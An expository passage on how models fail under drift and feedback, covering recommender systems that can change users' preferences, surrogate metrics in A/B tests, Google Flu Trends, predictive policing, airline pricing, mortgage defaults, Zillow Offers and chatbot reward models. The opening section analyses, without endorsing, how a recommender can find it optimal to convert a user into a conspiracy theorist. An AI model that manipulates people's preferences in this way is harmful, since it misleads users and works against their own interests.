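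They begin with the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, a system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The system's aim is to maximise the sum of its rewards. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the probability of what happens next is

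T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can change the world, the person, or both. If no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the mathematics cannot determine what the system should do.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his original state, Bob values each showing at −100. But after the first one he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further showing at 100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. Suppose that the original Bob values doing nothing at 0. If Bob's preferences at the time determine the value of each step, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps is worth

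−100 + 100(H − 1)

This is −100 for one step, 0 for two, 100 for three and 800 for ten. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system's best choice is to convert him. Yet the original Bob would value the same ten steps at −1,000. Asking Bob afterwards would not settle the disagreement, because only the converted Bob could answer.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise, and find a cost to each.

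| Notion | How it judges the system's actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person starts with | Can lock people into old preferences, or make them miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
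| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | May leave the system with little or nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | By the person's immediate reaction alone | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
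| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice, and pursuing those preferences can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction, as in Bob's case |

The drawback of maximising initial reward is perhaps the least obvious. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he values each step at −10 once he is a poet. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule keeps him one. Updating the system's model of his preferences from time to time would not necessarily help, because if Bob has been converted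 to conspiracy theories by then, he will ask for more of them.

No choice of horizon is safe either. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of problems in which preferences can change from one set to another but not back. They prove that influencing preferences is optimal over a long enough horizon if the average real-time reward after the change exceeds any average the system could achieve without it. Any reward lost at first becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps. A short horizon, however, ignores delayed harm. For example, clickbait gets clicks today but makes the service lose its users' trust later. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

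These examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real service. The framework also assumes that developers know everyone's possible preferences and can define what it would mean for the system to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues point out that better knowledge of preferences would not remove the disagreement between Bob's two selves. The influence could even seem good if the same numbers described a different situation, such as Bob hating his first week of exercise and loving it afterwards. A service therefore has to decide which influences are acceptable, and it can't do so from data alone.

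### Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term signals

A service with a long-term goal, such as keeping its subscribers, still has to make decisions before it knows the long-term results. Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which gives the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), these tests typically last between three days and three months, although companies care about outcomes over quarters or years.

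A surrogate index fills the gap with a prediction. Let S be a user's short-term behaviour, such as hours watched in the first week, X the user's other features, and Y the long-term outcome, such as whether the user is still a subscriber after six months. The company first estimates from past users

m(s, x) = E_past[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

It then calculates m(S, X) for everyone in the new test. The predicted long-term effect is the average of m(S, X) among users of the new version minus the average among users of the old one.

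This gives the right answer under two conditions. If T says which version a user received, they are:

- Surrogacy: E[ Y | T, S, X ] = E[ Y | S, X ]. Once the short-term behaviour is known, the version tells us nothing more about the average long-term outcome.
- Comparability: E_past[ Y | S, X ] = E_present[ Y | S, X ]. Past and present users with the same features and short-term behaviour have the same average long-term outcome.

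Comparability rules out concept drift between short-term behaviour and long-term outcomes, so a surrogate index can become stale like any other population model.

Suppose 80% of past viewers who watched a lot in their first week stayed for six months, compared with 50% of those who watched little. A new version with more sensational thumbnails raises the share of heavy viewers from 50% to 60%. The index predicts that retention will rise from 65% to 68%. The table compares this prediction with two possible outcomes.

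| | Old version | New version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted retention | 65% | 68% | +3 points |
| Actual retention if surrogacy fails | 65% | 60% | −5 points |
| Actual retention if comparability fails | 62.5% | 62% | −0.5 points |

In the first case, the thumbnails disappoint people, and only 70% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers who see the new version stay. In the second case, the thumbnails affect retention only through viewing, but the population has changed. Heavy viewers are now often people who binge on one series and then cancel, so 60% of them stay, compared with 65% of light viewers. In both cases, engagement rises and the index predicts a gain, but retention falls. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

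The two failures need different remedies. When comparability fails, the prediction is also wrong for users of the old version, so the service can find the problem without the new version and fix it by refitting the index to recent users. When surrogacy fails, the index predicts correctly for users of the old version, so refitting it to them would change nothing. The service needs long-term outcomes from people who received the new version.

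Surrogacy can fail even if a change affects the long-term outcome only through short-term behaviour. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which short-term viewing is S = T + U and the long-term outcome is Y = S + U. T is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and U can be thought of as a user's enthusiasm. The new version raises S by 1 and therefore Y by 1. Among past users of the old version, S equals U, so Y equals 2S, and an index fitted to their data predicts an effect of 2. The prediction is too high because extra viewing in those data always came with extra enthusiasm, while the new version increases viewing without changing enthusiasm.

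### How often short-term and long-term effects disagree

Sigerson and colleagues summarise a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 A/B tests analysed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

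Participants said reversals are more common with changes to signals of content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. The table gives three of the public examples Sigerson and colleagues cite.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users | Impressions about 0.4% higher after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
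| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent than in the control group after a year |

The Facebook quality test is field evidence that recommendations can change users' later behaviour. Because users were randomly assigned, news, seasons and rival services affected both groups alike and can't explain a lasting difference between them. But the results don't show that anyone's preferences changed. People may have learned to distrust the feed, for instance, or lost the habit of opening it. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, users at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

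The evidence that reversals are rare has gaps. A comparison of two weeks with two months would miss a reversal that takes a year. Companies tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so they seldom learn how those results would have developed. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so if a longer test would change 5% of decisions, as at Netflix, that would be at least 500 decisions a year.

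An effect can also change greatly in size without changing sign. A Pinterest experiment with notification badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Either kind of change could reverse a decision that depends on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

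Optimisation adds a further problem, which one participant called "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, changes that increased activity on day 7 also increased it on day 60. A team could raise its day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but this increase would probably not predict higher activity on day 60, because the earlier increases came from different kinds of changes. This is a causal Goodhart failure, and it can happen even if the index was accurate for every earlier experiment.

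### Remedies

The workshop's main recommendation is to run at least a few long experiments and compare their results with the predictions. Participants generally preferred a surrogate index learned from experiments to one learned from ordinary user records. In ordinary records, people with more free time both watch more and stay longer, so extra viewing appears to cause retention even when it doesn't. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, estimates from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

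An index learned from experiments on notifications may mislead a team that is changing the ranking of videos, and even for notifications, results become outdated as the notifications change. Chance can also create a correlation between short-term and long-term figures across many experiments, even if none of the changes had any effect, because a group that happens to include more enthusiastic users will have high figures for both. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the short-term effect on one half and the long-term effect on the other, so that the same chance differences can't affect both.

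Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the outcome itself. A company that wants to raise daily use over six months can look at daily use in the first week. This works less well for rare events, such as holiday bookings, and for products that have changed radically. Many participants distrusted complicated indices, because colleagues lose confidence in a number if nobody can explain why it changed.

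Longer experiments help measure delayed effects, but they do not settle whether users' preferences from before or after the recommender changed them should count. If a recommender has made people want more of what it offers, they may stay longer, and that will count as a success even in a two-year experiment.

Chen compared seven ways of estimating a long-term effect when a company knows the final outcomes of only some users. The surrogate index gave precise estimates when surrogacy held, but when it failed, the index's 95% confidence intervals often missed the true effect. In the Hillstrom email marketing experiment, which had 64,000 customers, the estimates were off by 24.9%, and the intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test detected the problem in just 11% of random splits of the data. The test did detect a failure of surrogacy in a Criteo advertising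 dataset with 14 million users. But in simulations, the test still missed harmful violations in larger samples, because the index's intervals also narrowed, making smaller violations harmful while they remained too small to detect.

This is compatible with the workshop's view that a biased index can still support good decisions. An estimate that is 25% too high usually has the right sign, so a company that only needs to know whether a change helps may decide correctly. The company is more likely to go wrong if the benefit is close to the cost, or if the company adds up the predicted effects of many changes.

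Chen recommends a method called PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, which uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions:

estimate = effect among users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes)

The number λ controls how much the predictions contribute. Suppose that some users in the thumbnail example where surrogacy fails have already completed their six months. The actual effect among them is −4.7 points, but the index predicts +2.8 for them and +3 for all users. With λ = 1, the estimate is −4.7 + (3 − 2.8) = −4.5, close to the true −5. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels almost all of the index's error, because it occurs in both.

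This correction needs enough known outcomes. In a sample of 30,000 Criteo users, few of whom bought anything, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. The correction also requires the users with known outcomes to be a random sample of everyone in the test, but in practice they are often the people who joined first. If the effect of the new version changes while people are still joining, PPI++ also fails, because it corrects the predictions for later users with the outcomes of earlier ones. If a company has to decide before it knows anyone's outcome, it can only use an index from an earlier group and rely on comparability. Chen advises retraining on outcomes from the current test whenever possible.

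## Forecasting and planning systems

A forecasting system can fail because the world has changed since its developers fitted the model. This at least partly explains the failures of Google Flu Trends, mortgage default models and the house-buying service Zillow Offers. In predictive policing and airline pricing, however, a model can go badly wrong even if the people it describes never change, because decisions based on it affect the data it receives. Refitting, the usual remedy for an outdated model, can then make those decisions worse.

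### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes this figure, typically about two weeks late. To build the model, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points to find the best matches. The final model used 45 terms.

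With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance. The closest match among 50 million series of independent random numbers would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the CDC's figures. But flu is seasonal, so any search that rises every winter will match it much more closely. Searches about high school basketball did, and the engineers removed them by hand, but they could do this only for terms that obviously had nothing to do with flu.

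The first version completely missed the 2009 influenza pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. This was probably because of overfitting, which means fitting a model to accidental features of its data. The model had partly learned to detect winter, which didn't help when flu spread at another time of year. One can also see the overfitting as a regressional Goodhart failure during training, since the engineers selected terms for their past correlation with flu.

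Google updated its Flu Trends model in 2009 and did not change it again until October 2013. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figures by early 2013.

Google's model began overestimating flu more than a year before the winter of 2012–13, so the first overestimates can't be explained by alarming news coverage that winter, which was commonly blamed for leading healthy people to search for flu. News about bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 also hadn't caused similar errors, but this is weaker evidence because Google may have used data from those years to fit the updated version of the model.

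Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely explanation for the overestimates. In June 2011, two months before the long run of overestimates began, Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms, so someone who searched for flu might then search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

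This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 terms, so outsiders couldn't check whether they included the affected searches. The second change came six months after the overestimates began, so it can only have added to them. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so some change will precede almost any error. Overfitting may have contributed too, since a search term that tracked flu by chance is unlikely to keep doing so. But such terms should cause errors in both directions, and these errors nearly always had the same sign.

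The failure after 2011 was therefore probably due mostly to the model ageing. The relation between flu and searches changed, which is concept drift. Google seems to have caused this drift, but not through its flu model, so for the model it was outside drift.

A simple projection from old CDC data and the time of year would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with a mean absolute error of 0.311 over the two years compared with 0.486. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, about 25% less than with CDC data alone. The combined method also used the flu model's recent errors, because an estimate that was too high one week was usually too high the next. The outdated model was therefore still useful, and Google could have corrected much of its error without knowing the cause.

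### Predictive policing

Some police departments use software to estimate the amount of crime in each district from recorded incidents, and they send more officers where the estimate is higher. Residents report some of these incidents, but officers discover others on patrol, which they can do only in the districts they visit.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the resulting feedback with an urn. The urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Every day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

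Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. B should then get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, 1,000 patrols find about 50 incidents in A and 55 in B, so B's share of the new balls is correct. But these balls increase B's share of later patrols, which raises its share of the next incidents found above 52.4%. B's share of the new balls is always greater than its share of the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

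The correction is to discard discovered incidents more often in the district that gets more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to B, the department keeps each incident found in B with 10% probability and each incident found in A with 90% probability. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 patrols.

| Share of patrols in B | Incidents found in B and A | B's share of incidents found | Incidents kept in B and A | B's share of incidents kept |
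|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 and 50 | 52.4% | 27.5 and 25 | 52.4% |
| 70% | 77 and 30 | 72.0% | 23.1 and 21 | 52.4% |
| 90% | 99 and 10 | 90.8% | 9.9 and 9 | 52.4% |

With the correction, the new balls have the right proportions no matter how the department has divided its patrols, so the urn gradually approaches those proportions too. But the department discards most of its data, keeping about 19 of 109 incidents in the last row. It could instead weight each incident in inverse proportion to the district's share of patrols, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Neither method works if one district gets no patrols.

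The runaway can be very slow when crime rates are this similar. If we ignore chance and start the urn with ten balls of each colour, B's share of patrols reaches two thirds only when the urn holds about 30,000 balls, which takes nearly 300,000 patrols. Over shorter periods, luck and history matter more. If the two districts have identical crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely. If the urn starts with a long and uneven record, the division stays close to that record, so the police never learn that the districts are the same.

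Past records can differ greatly from actual crime. Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data on drug crime in Oakland, California. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but estimates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Based on those estimates, the first district should have got 61% of the patrols. In simulations that used only discovered incidents, its share approached 100% within 1,000 days. The runaway was faster here partly because the crime rates differed more, and partly because each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. Removing balls kept the urn small, so each new incident had more influence.

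Reports from residents limit the runaway feedback because they come from every district, regardless of where the police go. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run division of patrols when the software uses both the incidents residents report and those police discover. For the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, and with equal weight on both kinds, the formula gives the first district 59.9% of the patrols, which is fairly close to the correct share of 56.7%.

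A department can apply the correction without access to the software's code by filtering incidents before entering them. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, the division of patrols fluctuated around the correct values with the filter but varied wildly between runs without it.

This failure is a case of feedback, and also of causal Goodhart, because recorded incidents become a worse guide to crime when the police act on them. Ageing plays no part, since the crime rates never change. Refitting more often would not help.

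Ensign and colleagues rely on proofs and simulations, which assume that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to the true rates. They acknowledge that their correction might not work otherwise. If officers record an offence in one district and overlook it in another, the corrected data would reflect what officers record, which may differ from the crimes people commit.

### The spiral-down effect in airline pricing

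Airlines sell seats on the same flight at different fares. If an airline sells too many cheap seats early, it may have none left for passengers who would pay more. It therefore reserves a number of seats, known as the protection level, for the high fare, and stops selling cheap tickets when only those seats remain. A standard method for two fares, Littlewood's rule, chooses the protection level so that

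P(high-fare demand ≤ protection level) = 1 − low fare / high fare

With fares of 400 and 100, the right-hand side is 0.75, so the airline reserves enough seats to meet high-fare demand on 75% of flights. Reserving one more seat is worthwhile if the chance of selling it for 400 is greater than a quarter.

The rule assumes that high-fare demand does not depend on whether cheap tickets are available. But many passengers will pay the high fare only if they cannot get a cheap ticket. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how such mistaken assumptions can make protection levels, high-fare sales and revenue fall systematically.

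Eijken's (2009) student thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, adapts one of their examples for calculation by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and every flight attracts 50 passengers, all of whom would pay 400 if there were no cheaper ticket. The airline begins by protecting all 60 seats, which is the best choice.

On the first flight there are no cheap tickets, so all 50 passengers pay 400 and the airline earns 20,000. It records high-fare demand of 50 and protects 50 seats on the next flight. The other ten seats go on sale for 100, and the first ten passengers buy them. The remaining 40 pay 400, so the airline earns 17,000. It records high-fare demand of 40, even though all 50 passengers would have paid 400.

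The airline calculates each protection level from all its flights so far, so the first record of 50 keeps the level at 50 for two more flights. By the fifth flight, three of the four records are 40, so the rule reduces the level to 40. The table shows the flights on which the level changes and revenue falls.

| Flight | Seats protected | Tickets sold at 400 | Tickets sold at 100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
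| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

By flight 257, the airline has lost 75% of its revenue, although its passengers are willing to pay as much as they were at the start. When the protection level eventually reaches zero, the airline forecasts no high-fare demand and sells no high-fare tickets, so its forecast is performatively stable and exactly right. If the airline had responded faster by basing its forecast on only the most recent flight, revenue would have fallen to 5,000 by the sixth flight.

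As Eijken points out, the causes are the false assumption about demand and the repeated updating of a model that contains it. Censored data isn't the cause, because recording only sales hides demand when an airline turns customers away, and the airline in this example turns nobody away.

But censoring can prevent a recovery. Suppose 70 flexible passengers want the 60 seats and the airline protects 30. The first 30 passengers buy cheap tickets, leaving 40 passengers for the 30 protected seats. An airline that counts all 40 will protect more seats on the next flight, but one that records only its 30 sales will not.

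The spiral can also happen with a more varied group of passengers. In an earlier conference paper with the same title as the 2006 article, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a plane with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 passengers who want only a cheap ticket arrive first, followed by 50 who would buy either and then 50 who buy only the expensive one. The best protection level is 95, which earns about 96 per flight. A manager who wrongly assumes there are just two groups of 75, one for each fare, would choose a level of 70 and earn about 91. But when the simulated manager kept adjusting the level in response to ticket sales, it fell to the worst possible value, where the airline earns only about 70, less than if the manager had never updated the wrong model.

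An airline can reduce the problem by modelling how passengers choose between the fares on offer. Eijken simulated a widely used pricing rule with an adjustment for passengers who switch fares, and found that the adjustment lessened the decline but did not eliminate it. A method that avoids a spiral by keeping protection levels steady can still earn little. Kleywegt and colleagues report that some practitioners already knew of the effect, but their own demonstration is mathematical and does not show how much money real airlines have lost this way.

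### Mortgage defaults

Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how many American mortgage borrowers would default. These models relied on information that lenders could document, such as a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home). But lenders can also learn things that are hard to document, which economists call soft information, for instance that a borrower may soon lose their job.

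*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that lenders stopped collecting soft information because of securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans to investors as securities. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to investigate the borrower. A lender that sells the loan has less reason to, because investors can't verify soft information and so won't pay more for it. The securitised share of new subprime loans, which are loans to riskier borrowers, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

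In an invented example, 100 loan applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have a 5% chance of default and the other 20 have a 50% chance. A lender that interviews them all and rejects the risky 20 will have a default rate of 5%. A lender that doesn't hold interviews will lend to all 100, and 14% will default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans will predict 5% for both. The relation between credit score and default differs between the two lenders' borrowers, although the applicants are the same.

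To test their argument, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans. They then predicted which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Among loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model predicted about 6%. Falling house prices can't explain this, because national prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

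Falling prices did matter for later loans. The table gives the average error (the actual default rate minus the predicted rate) for 2005 and 2006.

| Model | Loans issued in 2005 | Loans issued in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted to all loans from earlier years | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted, with actual later house prices as an input | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

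Refitting helped, but even the refitted model missed many defaults. These figures are better than a real forecaster could have achieved, because nobody could know in 2006 how many of the previous year's loans would default within two years, or how house prices would then change. The last row does not measure the effect of securitisation, because refitting would already have captured some of the earlier changes in lenders' behaviour.

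Other results support the soft-information explanation. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, about whom soft information would have been most useful. From 2003 onwards, they were also larger for loans with little documentation. When Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to the first few years and tested it on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero, so their method does not always predict too few defaults. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders increasingly ignored everything else.

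The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that lenders had an incentive to issue loans that scored well on the characteristics reported to investors, even if other information suggested the borrower was a bad risk. This would be an adversarial Goodhart failure, since lenders could profit from loans whose scores understated their risk. The paper also presents its findings as an example of the Lucas critique.

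However, default models also fail without securitisation. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested logistic regression, the traditional method, and machine-learning methods such as random forests on millions of loans of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016. Both types of model became inaccurate when applied to loans from other periods, including periods after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared.

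Kiefer and Mayock think the main problem is a changing link between what a lender knows when it issues a loan and what happens to the borrower afterwards. For instance, a small down payment is much riskier before a fall in house prices than before a rise. Training on data from both good and bad economic times generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the random forest.

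These findings show that ordinary ageing can ruin a default model, but they don't rule out an additional effect of securitisation before 2007. Ageing alone doesn't obviously explain why errors were larger for loans with little documentation, since both kinds of loan were common in the same neighbourhoods. But Rajan and colleagues did not know how much each lender securitised. Their case relies on market-wide trends over a decade when much else changed, so it can't establish how many of the unexpected defaults were due to lenders' incentives.

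### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It renovated the homes and resold them. To decide how much to offer, it had to forecast what each home would sell for three to six months later.

In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In the third quarter it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, so it reduced their value in its accounts by about $304 million. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

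Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, while Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* reports 3,036 sales. The $304 million is about $31,000 per home bought.

Zillow Group's own explanation was that house prices had been too hard to predict. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on a call that the company had planned to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead, it made 5.76% on its homes in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Its forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by more than it had thought possible. Barton mentioned the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Ali Wolf, an outside economist quoted in Builder, said that COVID "broke our models".

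This is consistent with drift. Zillow had tested its forecasts on historical data, so its estimate of how large its errors could be also came from earlier markets. But even an up-to-date model can't predict every change in house prices, so a better-maintained model might not have avoided the losses.

Sellers' decisions are another possible explanation. Suppose every home will resell for $400,000 and Zillow offers whatever it predicts. Half of its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so its average error is zero. If owners accept 15% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones, three quarters of the homes it buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by $10,000 on average. This Goodhart failure requires no drift, because owners are more likely to sell when Zillow's forecast is too high.

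Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. This kind of selection could therefore have been substantial, but the low acceptance rate doesn't show that it occurred, since owners may decline an offer for many reasons. Selection of constant strength would also have reduced profits in every quarter, so it can't by itself explain the swing from a profit to a loss.

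Drift and selection could have made each other worse. If prices stop rising, forecasts based on the previous months will be too high, and more owners will want to accept Zillow's offers. Zillow would then buy the most homes when it was overpaying the most. It did buy about three times as many homes as it sold in the third quarter, but a shortage of renovation workers had also delayed its sales. Such delays increase the risk by giving prices more time to move between purchase and resale.

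To separate drift from selection, one could compare the homes Zillow bought with homes whose owners declined its offer and sold to someone else. If selection contributed, Zillow's forecasts should have been further above the eventual sale price for the homes it bought than for the others. The company's announcement contains only totals, which are compatible with either explanation.

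## Language models as models of human preference and opinion

Developers want a chatbot to give answers that people find useful, but they can't ask people about every possible answer, so they train a reward model to predict how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a population model of the people who compared answers for the developer, at the time they did so, and its score is the proxy. Some researchers use a language model directly as a population model, by having it answer surveys in place of people.

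### How reward models work

To collect training data, developers show people a prompt x with two answers, a and b, and record which answer they prefer. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, describe the usual way to turn these choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, half of people should prefer each. If the scores differ by 1, about 73% should prefer the answer with the higher score. Developers fit r by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot π to maximise

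E[ r(x, a) ] − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

where the KL term measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the original chatbot, π_ref. A smaller τ allows larger changes, so it means more optimisation pressure. Under this formula, the best chatbot gives answer a with a probability proportional to π_ref(a | x) × exp(r(x, a)/τ).

Neither formula contains a date, so comparisons from different years are treated as repeated measurements of the same thing. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons a month between formal and chatty answers. In the first year 80% of people prefer the formal answer, and in the second year only 30% do. Over both years the share is 55%, so formal answers score ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher than chatty ones. The table shows what happens if the original chatbot is formal half the time and users keep their second-year tastes.

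| Training | Formal answers | Users who get the style they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| τ = 1 | 55% | 48% |
| τ = 0.2 | 73% | 41% |
| τ = 0.1 | 88% | 35% |

Optimisation turns a slight majority in old data into an overwhelming one in the chatbot's answers. The failure here comes entirely from the change in tastes, although strong optimisation of a reward model can also fail without drift, as the results on heavy-tailed errors showed.

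Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the same assumptions and data, so the chatbot goes out of date in the same way. This matters more the faster people's preferences change.

### Moral choices over several days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 recruits, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average.

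When participants answered the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Someone answering by coin toss would do so 34% to 38% of the time rather than 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one came up more often. On the least stable comparison, participants departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by answering at random.

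People can give inconsistent answers without their values changing. In the Bradley–Terry model, this happens most often when two options have similar scores. Two answers to the same question will disagree about half the time if the scores differ by 0.2, but only 9% of the time if they differ by 3. Keswani and colleagues found more inconsistency on comparisons that were harder for the participant. They argue that the instability is therefore more than random noise, but fixed values with some noise would produce the same pattern.

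To look for changes in the values themselves, they fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared a person's models on 10,000 random pairs of patients, using the measure

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the result is 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. The table shows the four groups they formed by splitting participants near the middle of each measure.

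| Repeated answers | Models from different sessions | People | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They rely more and more on the feature they consider most important |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | They do the same, but start with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weigh many features in much the same way each time |
| Unstable | Changing | 153 | They change the weight of features, or answer partly at random |

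Comparing a person's models across sessions doesn't cleanly separate real change from inconsistency. Each session's model is based on only 60 answers, so someone who answers inconsistently will get different models even if their values are fixed. The two measures of stability had a correlation of 0.65. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot show why someone changed. A person who comes to rely on one feature may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. A developer would want to ignore the first change and follow the second, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

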